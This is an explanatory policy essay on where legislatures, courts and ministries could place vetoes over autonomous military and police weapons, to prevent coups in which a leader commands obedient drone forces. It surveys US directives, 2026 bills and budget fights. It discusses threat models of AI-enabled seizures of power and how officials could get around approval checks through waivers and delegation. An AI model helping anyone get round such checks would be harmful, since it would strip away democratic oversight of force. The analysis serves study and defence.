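# Where to place a multi-institution veto over military and police AI: purchase, deployment, activation or each use of force

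## What is being approved, and who has to agree?

A multi-institution veto over military and police AI is a rule that allows automated force only if several separate institutions agree, for example a legislature, a court and a defense ministry. Each institution is an approver and can stop any step that requires its agreement by refusing. These rules are mainly meant to prevent coups, including those by a sitting leader against the rest of the state. Much depends on whether the institutions must agree when the government buys a system, when it sends the system to a theater of war or gives it a job at home, when someone switches it on, or each time it fires on a target.

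Most of the debate concerns autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department defines these as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons with a human supervisor if they can choose and attack a target without waiting for that person.

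How close armed forces are to relying on such weapons is disputed. Bloomberg News reviewed an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine, which describes systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor and states that future wars may call for "completely autonomous systems". In the same report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official replies that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The US military also plans to gather its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

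### Why people want a veto

Seizing a state by force has always required many people to drive the trucks, surround the parliament and perhaps shoot, and any of them can refuse or stall until the moment has passed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar build on this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), an analysis from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They count over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but note that mature democracies rarely see even an attempt. They attribute this to soldiers staying loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to do the same. Machines that obey one commander would remove both the loyalty and the expectation. The whole army would not have to consist of machines, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they kept other forces from intervening.

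Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in March 2026. He contrasted soldiers, who can question or refuse an unlawful command, with 10 million drones under a single leader (Business Today, *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army*, 2026). Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also cites officials who slow an order down without openly defying it, and the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024.

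The evidence for this argument is stronger on people than on machines. Soldiers have refused orders many times, but as far as is known, nobody has attempted a coup with an autonomous army, and Forethought ties the danger to AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. Still, if the forecast is right, the check will disappear gradually as armies replace people, without anyone deciding to abolish it. A veto is an attempt to rebuild that check in institutions before the people who now provide it are gone.

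One could try to put it back in the weapons instead. Holland Michel (2024), in *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, takes up the question of whether autonomous weapons should be allowed to disobey orders, and Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to refuse illegal ones. The trouble comes in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal and the software has to follow somebody's reading of the law. If its designers train it to defer to a committee, then, as Forethought points out, the committee could stage the coup. A veto carries less of this risk because it is purely negative. A court that can only refuse may keep drones in their depot, but it cannot send them anywhere. (It may also ground drones that the country badly needs, which is the price.)

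### The 2025 proposal

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose a rule that no one person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders would either pass through several officials in the normal military hierarchy or need "approval from multiple high-ranking officials with possible judicial vetoes". An appendix sketches both designs.

Under the hierarchical design, lower-level officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general who wants a large force has to go through human subordinates. This keeps something close to the old check, but a president who needs only part of the force can choose which officers to ask. If 4,000 drones are divided into groups of 20, 200 officers command them, and a president who wants 400 drones needs only 20 of those officers, or one in ten.

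The joint-approval design lets a large group of weapons act together, but several people must approve its orders before they take effect, and larger changes in strategic objectives need more approvers. The rule names the approvers in advance, so nobody can look for subordinates who are willing to approve an order. But these "high-ranking officials" may all work for the same president, and a court veto over unlawful orders is only a possibility.

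Neither design specifies the stage of a weapon's life at which approval is required. An "order" could be an order to move, to arm or to fire. The same work also calls for several government bodies to oversee both the development and the deployment of military AI, and suggests contracts under which an AI company could veto especially dangerous deployments. It acknowledges uncertainty about which specific rules would work best. Forethought's later list of policy ideas includes geofencing (technical limits on where a weapon will work), a cap on how much autonomous force one person may command, and multi-party authorization, but it doesn't specify the stage at which authorization would apply.

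### One drone, four points of approval

Suppose a country owns 4,000 armed drones, all autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. The legislature funded them to defend the coast, and they are kept in coastal depots with their weapons inert. One evening the president orders 400 of them to the capital, saying they are needed to protect government buildings from a violent crowd. A technician at the depot can't tell whether that is the real reason or whether the order is the first step in a plan by a usurper, meaning a person or small group, in or out of office, who tries to take or keep power unlawfully.

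A *purchase veto* is a power to refuse the funding, the contract or the acquisition. For any one of the 400 drones, it would have applied at the budget stage, before the drone existed. The approvers had a type of weapon, a quantity and a stated purpose to consider, and their single decision covered all 4,000.

After delivery, the armed forces sent the drone to the coast. A *deployment veto* covers sending a system already in service to a theater or giving it a domestic role. Watching the sea for hostile ships takes place on home soil but is directed at a foreign attacker, whereas holding back a crowd in the capital is fully a domestic role. The president's order therefore counts as a new deployment even though the drone never leaves the country.

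When the drone arrives, its weapon is still disabled. An *activation veto* applies to the step that makes the weapon usable, whether that takes a code, a physical key or a software release. For an autonomous weapon, this may be the last decision a human has to make, which is why the words "once activated" in the Pentagon's definition are important.

Then someone climbs over a barrier and the drone's software classifies the movement as an attack. An *engagement veto* would apply to this one strike. With such a veto, the weapon would have to wait for outside agreement before every shot, so in practice it would no longer be autonomous.

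Approvers know more at each later stage but have less time to decide. At purchase, they can deliberate for months about uses that nobody has yet ordered. At engagement, they know the place, the target and the stated reason, but if each of the 400 drones finds one target in an hour, approvers must make a decision every nine seconds on average.

An approved system can also change after the vote. A drone that recognizes ships may, after a software update, recognize people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the software-driven "kill chain", the steps from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Forethought would put similar guardrails on general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a coup force. Both views are reasons not to limit a veto to machines with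 weapons attached. And if a veto applies to "autonomous weapons" as the defense ministry defines them, the ministry could widen or narrow the veto by changing its definition. That could happen in the United States, where, according to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the defense secretary to update the governing directive within 90 days and to review it every year.

### What counts as agreement

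An institution that is only notified of a decision cannot veto it. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president may create the planned US Autonomous Warfare Command under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days of doing so. The command's four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, so the Senate could block the appointment but not the command itself. Vincent writes instead that a new command of this kind needs a statute. The National Law Review account is more specific, since it cites the legal provision and the precedent of Space Command in 2019, though it agrees that the special budget and acquisition powers may require legislation. Even where legislation is required, a refusal stops very little if an official has another way to reach the same result. The Pentagon memo that Vincent obtained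 says that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

A 2026 bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require senior defense officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, including cyber operations and lethal targeting, and to notify Congress (*Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*). For most fully autonomous weapons, the defense secretary would have to petition Congress, and the system could not enter service unless Congress passed a joint resolution naming it. Only this second requirement gives Congress a veto. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes its exceptions, including one for supervised systems that defend a local point or platform against saturation attacks. Some coastal defense drones could plausibly qualify, and would then already be in service without a vote of approval if a president wanted to use them in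 the capital.

The strength of a veto depends on the independence of the approvers more than on their number. Approvers are independent if the person seeking approval cannot appoint, command or dismiss them at will. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the special prosecutor who was investigating him over Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, the deputy attorney general also refused, and the third in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order.

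Suppose, for illustration, that each official has a 20 percent chance of approving an unlawful order. Three approvers who decide separately, and whom the president cannot replace, will all agree 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). If the president can dismiss anyone who refuses and try up to ten people in each post, the chance of finding someone willing is about 89 percent for one post (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and about 71 percent for all three. Real officials talk to one another and share parties and fears, so the 0.8 percent figure is too optimistic. If the three always decided alike, the figure would be 20 percent. Legal protection from dismissal therefore does not guarantee that approvers will disagree with the president.

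The same caution applies to rules about human control and to safeguards that exist only as Pentagon policy. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that calls for human oversight or approval of lethal force, which an officer under the president's command could provide. An expert named Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Pentagon directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised by the executive branch" without Congress. An approver whose role depends on the president's permission has no independent power to block the president's decisions.

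Approval rules also differ in what happens when the approver does nothing. Under *positive approval*, the action can't start until the approver says yes, whereas under a *stop vote* it can proceed until the approver votes to end it. If the country's legislature holds a positive approval over domestic deployment, the 400 drones stay on the coast until it votes, so a president gains nothing by locking the chamber doors. If it holds only a stop vote, the president can deploy the drones and lock the doors to prevent the legislature from ending the deployment. The human-controlled off-switch that Forethought recommends for autonomous weapons works like a stop vote, since the weapons keep running until somebody reaches the switch.

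American procedure further widens the gap between stop votes and positive approval. A joint resolution goes to the president for signature, so a resolution to halt an operation the president wants will usually need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. With all 100 senators voting, 34 can keep the operation going. Under positive approval, a majority against the operation in either chamber is enough to prevent it. The case for stop votes is that a missing approval may not mean legislators object. They may be asleep, scattered or dead, and an enemy fleet may attack before a quorum can meet.

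### Three tests

Enforceability depends on whether anyone can see a breach and stop it. The legislature is better placed to detect that 400 drones have left the coast if it has its own tracking data than if it relies on a ministry log kept by the president's appointees. Stopping the drones is harder. A court ruling against the use of a human army works because officers are willing to refuse orders that violate it. Automation removes that check, so a veto over an automated force needs another way to take effect, such as a technical lock or people outside the force whose work the drones depend on.

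A veto can fail in an emergency in two ways. It may lapse too easily, because the law contains a waiver, a power to set the requirement aside in stated circumstances, and the president decides whether those circumstances exist. Forethought expects less scrutiny in a crisis, with militaries rushing deployments in wartime and heads of state fielding AI under emergency powers. The veto may also be so rigid that it leaves the coast undefended during a real attack, and a sensible legislature will repeal such a veto beforehand or never pass it. The president's claim of a violent crowd raises both risks, because the approvers have to act before they know whether it is true.

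Resistance to a usurper is the most demanding of the three, because the person trying to get round the veto knows the rule, may hold the highest office in the country and can prepare for months. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. It still thinks safeguards are worth having, partly because some can't be removed without other people's consent, and partly because many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. If Forethought is right, a veto can be useful without being unbreakable. Its usefulness depends on how many people outside the usurper's control would have to cooperate in breaking it, how long that would take, and whether anyone able to resist would notice while the drones were still on the coast.

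## What approvals do autonomous weapons need now?

In the United States, Congress votes on funding for autonomous weapons, but no institution outside the Defense Department has to agree before one enters service. The department's main rule is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 edition requires three senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

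The directive binds only the Defense Department, so police forces and border agencies could buy the same drone without this review. It covers non-lethal as well as lethal weapons, so it would apply to a military drone that fires rubber bullets. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines and anything that isn't a weapon system. It may therefore not cover software that recommends targets to an officer. CSIS's idea of treating the whole kill chain as a weapon would partly close this gap.

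### Two reviews and a waiver

Suppose the US Navy wants the coastal drones from the earlier example. Before formal development begins, it needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. In a major program, formal development starts at "Milestone B", when the Defense Department commits to engineering a product. In smaller programs, it starts after the preliminary design review. The Navy may already have prototypes by then.

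The three officials check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the drone will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request further input from an operator. The navy must show them its safeguards against tampering, its test plans and a preliminary legal review.

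The fielding review comes before the department makes the weapon available for real operations, rather than tests, exercises or experiments. Prototypes need it too, so the navy can't avoid the review by calling the drones an experiment before sending them on patrol. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment signs in place of the research under secretary, and the policy under secretary and the vice chairman sign again. At this stage they look for realistic tests, trained operators, a finished legal review, and evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram the drones if they don't work as intended.

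Most of these checks concern whether the weapon does what its commander intends. That makes sense for preventing accidents, but nobody designed the directive to prevent coups. The 400 drones on their way to the capital would be doing exactly what the president intended, so they could pass every technical test. Lawyers also review the weapon under domestic law and the law of war, but long before anyone gives the unlawful order.

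The department exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review and sends them through ordinary acquisition channels. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, is exempt if it has no autonomous mode. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and aim only at equipment. Supervised weapons that protect the department's deployed uncrewed or remotely piloted vehicles from hostile equipment are also exempt. So are autonomous weapons, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

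Drones that guard a naval base against a swarm of robotic boats might therefore be exempt, but drones that hunt ships along the open coast probably would not be. The exemption depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, and the department decides whether a system qualifies. It must document that decision, but the directive does not require it to show the document to anyone outside the department.

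Approval also doesn't cover every later version of a weapon. Officials must review a modified version again, before both development and fielding, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved. The software update that teaches a ship-hunting drone to recognize people should require a new review. So should an update that gives a remotely operated drone an autonomous mode, unless the new use is exempt. Whether a review happens depends largely on how "substantially" is interpreted and on the armed service that wants the update, because that service submits the request.

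The U.S. Department of Defense directive is less clear about what happens if the president gives an unmodified drone a new job. Its provisions on repeat reviews refer to modified versions and variants. The directive also requires combatant commanders, who run military operations in a region or field, to use autonomous weapons in line with the weapons' approval. They may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption unless the senior officials specifically approve. A commander who turned base-defense drones on a crowd would violate this rule. The rule is the closest the directive comes to a deployment veto, but the commander who must obey it also receives the president's order.

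In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who sign the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date for the waiver or require notice to Congress. The waiver covers the senior reviews and the guidelines for them, but not the directive's separate requirements for testing and for legal review by the services.

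### Six signatures, one department

The two reviews require six signatures from four officials, any of whom can refuse. This is better than leaving the decision to one person because the officials have different responsibilities, their staffs look at the evidence separately, and people who didn't design the weapon have to approve it.

The directive requires approval from several officials but not from several institutions, because all four officials answer to the secretary of defense, who answers to the president. The president can also dismiss them, as Donald Trump did with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in February 2025. The Senate confirms them, so it has a say in who holds these posts, but it does not vote on the weapons they approve.

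The waiver weakens even this. If each official has a 20 percent chance of approving an unlawful request, as in the earlier illustration, all three officials in the fielding review would approve it 0.8 percent of the time. Only one of the four has to ask for a waiver, and the chance that at least one is willing is about 59 percent (1 − 0.8⁴). If the deputy secretary agrees 20 percent of the time, the waiver succeeds in about 12 percent of cases, about fifteen times as often as the ordinary route. A real deputy secretary may be more cautious, but a waiver requires only two willing people, and the president can replace both.

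### What Congress has added and proposed

So far Congress has mainly asked for information. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of changes to the directive, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. Legislators may cut off money later because of what they read in these reports, but the reporting requirements don't give Congress a vote before a weapon enters service.

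In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the review process into law through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defense policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the proposal would add testing criteria, require that operators have the means to supervise and stop a weapon, and make the department keep records of how the weapon selects targets. It would also create a repository for data on failures and near misses, and it encourages the department to use more of the technology. The Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

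A statute would make the review harder to abolish, because a secretary would need Congress to change the law. But codifying the existing process would leave the decision with officials in the same department. The bill also doesn't spell out what human judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The testing office that would have to check the weapons faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut, according to the Arms Control Association.

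None of this was law by early December 2026. The committee had approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026), but a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed on July 14, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against. It needed 60. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* attributes the failure to Democrats, whose leader objected to military action involving Iran and to the size of the budget, so autonomous weapons do not seem to have been the obstacle.

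The House narrowly passed its version in July, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. On December 2 negotiators were still working on a final text, and party leaders were considering attaching it to a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, lawmakers will have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Defense Daily reports, and they wrote most of the year's proposals on military AI.

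Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would prohibit the department from developing, buying, fielding or using an autonomous weapon unless the weapon fell under an exception and the secretary certified that it had passed legal review and testing. Other autonomous weapons would need a joint resolution of approval from Congress, the veto already described.

The exceptions resemble those in the directive, but Gillibrand drops the one for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and adds one for intercepting surface-to-air missiles. She also limits the local-defense exception more tightly, to a specific area, a specific period of operation and targets that are military objects. The definition expressly excludes individuals. Even if coastal drones entered service under this exception, the law would forbid the president to use them against a crowd, though it would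 not physically prevent the attack.

The bill requires a separate approval for "high-consequence" AI, which includes autonomous weapons, but a single official can give it if they rank at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, asked in *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* what such a law achieves if Emil Michael, an under secretary and a strong advocate of military AI, can give the approval himself.

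The secretary would also have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first operational deployment of each category of high-consequence AI. In "extraordinary circumstances", the secretary could notify them up to 48 hours afterward. Because the duty covers only the first deployment of a category, the president might be able to move drones from the coast to the capital without notifying them again. The delayed notice would help a usurper even more, because a coup may be over within 48 hours.

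Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, introduced in March, leaves more to the secretary. It would prohibit the department from using lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision. Other uses of AI in such weapons would have to comply with the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. Because the bill specifies that version, the department could not loosen this legal requirement by rewriting its directive.

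The secretary could, however, waive these limits for a particular system for up to one year and renew the waiver for up to a year at a time. The bill sets no maximum number of renewals. The secretary may not delegate the decision and must certify in writing to the defense committees that extraordinary national security circumstances require the waiver. Congress does not vote at any stage, but it must receive notice, with the certification and the reasons, within five days after the secretary issues a waiver for development or fielding. It must receive another notice if the system is substantially modified.

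Slotkin's bill also makes the secretary certify that the weapon is no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent". This could prevent many accidents, but it may weaken protection against coups. A soldier who refuses to fire on a parliament also produces a result the commander did not intend, so if refusals count as errors, a machine that never refuses will score better.

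A separate clause of the bill may be more useful in the capital. It would ban the department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The secretary could not waive this ban for the 400 drones, even if the president asked. But the president could still claim to have a legal basis, and somebody would need to be able to stop the drones while a court considered the claim.

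In *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association said the two bills' exceptions are strict because senior officials would have to justify them credibly, though he conceded that a determined department will find a way around Congress. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict noted that waivers are common in national security law. For weapons that could kill civilians with little human involvement, he would prefer an affirmative vote of Congress to a waiver that requires only a presidential determination and a report. The need to justify an exception restrains officials who care about their credibility with Congress, but a usurper has little reason to care. Chappell's rule is clearly stronger against a usurper because the weapon would stay out of service unless Congress voted for it.

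### The push for speed

While Congress debates whether to put the review into law, the administration wants to make it faster. The deadline in the president's June memorandum for updating the directive was September 3. *Gallego Warns Pentagon Against Rushing Autonomous Weapons Policy*, from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, says the update was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and help the department adapt commercial and open-source AI. It isn't clear from public reporting whether the department has issued a new edition.

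Gallego sent the department six questions about the revision, including how it would prevent friendly fire and whether enemies might provoke accidents to turn allies against US bases. These concerns are narrower than the fear of a coup, but they suggest that the armed forces also have an interest in careful review, because their own troops are among the first people a badly tested weapon endangers.

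The department's case for speed rests largely on the war in Ukraine. Announcing plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the war shows the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", more than for any particular drone. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* describes his plan to combine procurement with operations and move decisions and money closer to frontline units. The administration has also requested $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Reviewers may therefore soon have many more systems to consider.

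The current directive fits this kind of war awkwardly. A substantial change in expected enemy countermeasures can send a modified weapon back for review. If an enemy found a new way to jam the coastal drones every two weeks and each review took a month, the approved version would always be out of date, and ships and crews could be lost in the meantime. Delay alone is also a poor safeguard, because leaving a file unread for six months doesn't protect anyone from a usurper. The department can fairly want quicker answers, but there is a danger that it will get them by making it harder for an official to refuse.

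A memo that Hegseth signed on September 28 poses some of this danger, though it covers weapons and other equipment for defeating hostile drones, not autonomous weapons in general. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the main changes. Lawyers should complete weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. When tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals so troops can start using a system before the paperwork is finished.

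The memo also requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation, which goes to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. The secretary later issued a corrected version of the memo, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

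These rules still require positive approval on paper, because silence doesn't count as consent. Requiring reasons for a refusal is also good discipline and leaves a record that investigators could use. But ExecutiveGov mentions no matching duty to explain an approval. Officials who refuse must write a justification and send it up, and those who stay silent can expect a call from the secretary's office, so over time reviewers who value their careers may find it easier to approve. Members of a court or legislature outside the department would feel this pressure much less, because the secretary's office has no authority over them.

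If Congress doesn't legislate for the Autonomous Warfare Command, the department can also use authority delegated by the secretary. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project to set up the command, raised this option in a one-page memo dated November 30. They plan to discuss the command's proposed acquisition and "service-like" powers with Congress by December 31 and to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. Vincent reports that both men answer directly to Hegseth.

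The secretary can't delegate money or powers that Congress has never granted. But the department itself created the reviews under Directive 3000.09, so unless Congress writes the approvers into law, the department could amend the directive and give the fielding review to the new command, whose mission is to build up unmanned forces quickly. The secretary would have to notify Congress of the change but would not need its consent. Nothing in Vincent's account suggests that the project's leaders want to take over the reviews.

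## What can a veto on purchase stop?

The Defense Department can't lawfully buy a drone with money Congress hasn't granted, though it can move its own reviews from one office to another. Under the US Constitution, the government can spend Treasury money only under an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend up to a stated sum for a stated purpose. Officials who knowingly spend more than the stated sum commit a crime, although no one is known to have been prosecuted for it.

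A legislature that dislikes the plan for 4,000 coastal drones can refuse the money, pay for only 1,000, or pay for all of them on condition that the navy doesn't buy software that recognizes people. It can also hold back half the money until a testing office reports, which gives it some control after the vote.

Congress has stopped a working weapon this way. In September 1985 a US Air Force fighter destroyed a satellite with a missile. That December Congress barred spending on further tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union resumed its own, and kept the ban in later years. The Air Force couldn't finish testing the missile and canceled it in 1988. Other countries track satellites, so a test would have been hard to hide.

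A veto on purchase is comparatively easy to enforce because the approver doesn't have to stop a machine that already exists. Purchases require positive approval, so if the legislature does nothing, the navy gets no new drones. Large orders also leave traces. A company that builds 4,000 armed drones needs a factory, parts, workers and regular payments, and auditors can compare all of these with the contract. A president who decides to seize power can't use drones that the legislature refused two years earlier, no matter how many officials the president has dismissed since.

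The drafters of the Constitution saw a similar danger in standing armies, so they limited appropriations for armies to two years, after which a president needs new money. But since 1904 government lawyers have read the limit as covering the raising and support of troops, not their weapons, so money for weapons can stay available for longer. If drones replace soldiers, more of the cost of an army will fall outside the limit.

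### Germany's vote on each large contract

Even after its annual budget is approved, Germany's defense ministry must get the agreement of the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it signs a contract worth more than €25 million. That was still the threshold in 2025, despite calls to raise it.

The committee can approve a machine without approving its weapons. In 2018 it approved a lease of Israeli Heron TP drones, which can carry missiles, but left the missiles for a later decision. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, who were in the governing coalition, declined to support arming the drones. The committee approved the missiles only in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

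The governing parties normally hold a majority on the committee, so a chancellor with a loyal majority would meet little resistance. In 2020 the refusal came from a coalition partner that the chancellor could not control. The delay left German troops without armed drones that their commanders wanted.

Congress can't copy the German rule directly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can bind the executive only through a measure that passes both chambers and goes to the president. A committee therefore can't hold a legally binding veto over a contract. Committees still have informal influence because departments depend on them for next year's funding.

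### From $225 million to $55 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops, tests and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. The Cipher Brief reports that at a hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the group's budget was to rise from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in 2027, about 240 times as much. She also said the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 was never designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating".

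The administration put most of this money, $53.6 billion, in a separate request outside the regular budget. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, $16.9 billion of this would go to unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defenses against drones, $13.5 billion to logistics, $4.5 billion to "collaborative autonomy", and $4.3 billion to staff and institutional systems. A legislature worried about coups could treat these items differently. Michael also wants autonomous systems that find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and these would be of little use against a parliament.

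The two budget routes require different majorities in the Senate. A regular appropriations bill needs a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so it usually needs some votes from the minority party. The administration chose budget reconciliation for the drone money. This fast-track procedure for certain spending, tax and debt measures needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so a president whose party controls both chambers can get the money without any votes from the opposition.

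Before Congress can use reconciliation, both chambers must adopt the same budget resolution, which sets how much committees may increase the deficit. The House adopted one on July 22 by 216 votes to 214, so one member changing sides would have defeated it. The resolution allowed the House Armed Services Committee to add no more than $60 billion over ten years, compared with the $350 billion the administration wanted for defense, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). By mid-November the Senate had not adopted a resolution. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) adds that the House meant the $60 billion for urgent needs in the conflict with Iran, so drones might have received little of it.

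Some of the resistance came from the president's fellow Republicans. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, called a new reconciliation bill with defense money "not an option", and that Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee, took a similar view. Hegseth said in October that he would keep pushing for the full sum whatever happened in the elections. After the Democratic victories in November, Republicans had until January 3 to pass such a bill without Democratic votes.

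Later in November, Senate appropriators released a bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular appropriations. Only $6.2 billion would go to drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to MeriTalk. The bill the House committee approved in June includes $1 billion for the group, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate's $3 billion is more than 13 times what the group had in fiscal 2026, but a small part of what the administration wanted.

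In the meantime, a stopgap law continued the previous year's funding through December 11. It bars the department from starting new programs, producing items that Congress had not previously funded for production, or raising production rates above the 2026 level. The default therefore protects against new weapons better than against existing ones. It is also indiscriminate and can hold up an urgent air-defense program along with a dangerous one.

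Michael's comments suggest that the veto can limit purchases. Without the reconciliation money, he said, "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. But he also said that the department might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones. If Congress cuts the total and lets the department choose what to buy, the department may keep the drones and cut crewed aircraft, which could be worse for preventing coups than granting the whole request.

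None of this shows that Congress would use the power to prevent a coup. House appropriators called the administration's plan "risky and uncoordinated" because it bypassed the annual budget process, and many Democrats objected to the total and to the conflict with Iran. A president who asked for the same drones through the normal process, at a lower price and in peacetime, might have faced much less resistance.

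### When a small budget buys a large force

A spending limit can still allow a very large number of drones. ExecutiveGov describes a program to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. At that price, the Senate's additional $3 billion would buy about a million, and the 400 drones the president ordered to the capital would cost under $1.2 million.

These one-way attack drones would be less useful to a usurper than patrol drones that can hold a street for days, and some may need human pilots until someone adds the right software. But if a few hundred machines can be enough for a usurper, a legislature should limit their number and capabilities as well as their cost. Germany's threshold has a similar weakness, since a contract for 8,000 such drones could fall below €25 million and never reach the committee.

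An agency could also avoid a veto on weapons purchases by ordering 2,000 drones for surveying and adding explosives later. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and both sides in Ukraine have armed civilian models. A legislature could require approval for any large fleet that someone could quickly arm, but it would then have to review many harmless purchases by firefighters and mapmakers. Police forces may also buy drones through local budgets that the national legislature never sees.

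### After the purchase

Refusing money stops much less once the government has paid for the drones. In 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to give the Defense Department $152.4 billion, and it had committed $148.5 billion of that by the end of September 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig. The Democrats who take over in January can investigate the contracts but can't easily get the money back.

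After a drone fleet has been bought, the institutions that hold the veto could still refuse to pay for spare parts, maintenance and replacement batteries. Over a year or two, this might ground much of the fleet. It wouldn't stop a president who needs the drones for one night and has charged batteries at the depot.

Software creates a harder problem, because new software can change what a drone does after the approvers have voted on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes some facts about how such changes happen, which both sides agreed on in a lawsuit over Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A copy of Claude on a Defense Department system stays the same until someone replaces it. Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software, so it trains a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers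 test before operational use. They give the new model realistic tasks and compare its behavior with earlier results and with human responses.

Each replacement is therefore a natural point to ask for approval again. A legislature could fund a drone with a named version of its software and withhold the next payment until independent testers have examined the new version. Currently, the department does the testing with its cloud providers, and no outside institution has to agree. The rule would suit a large model that changes every few months better than drone software that engineers rewrite weekly to defeat enemy jamming.

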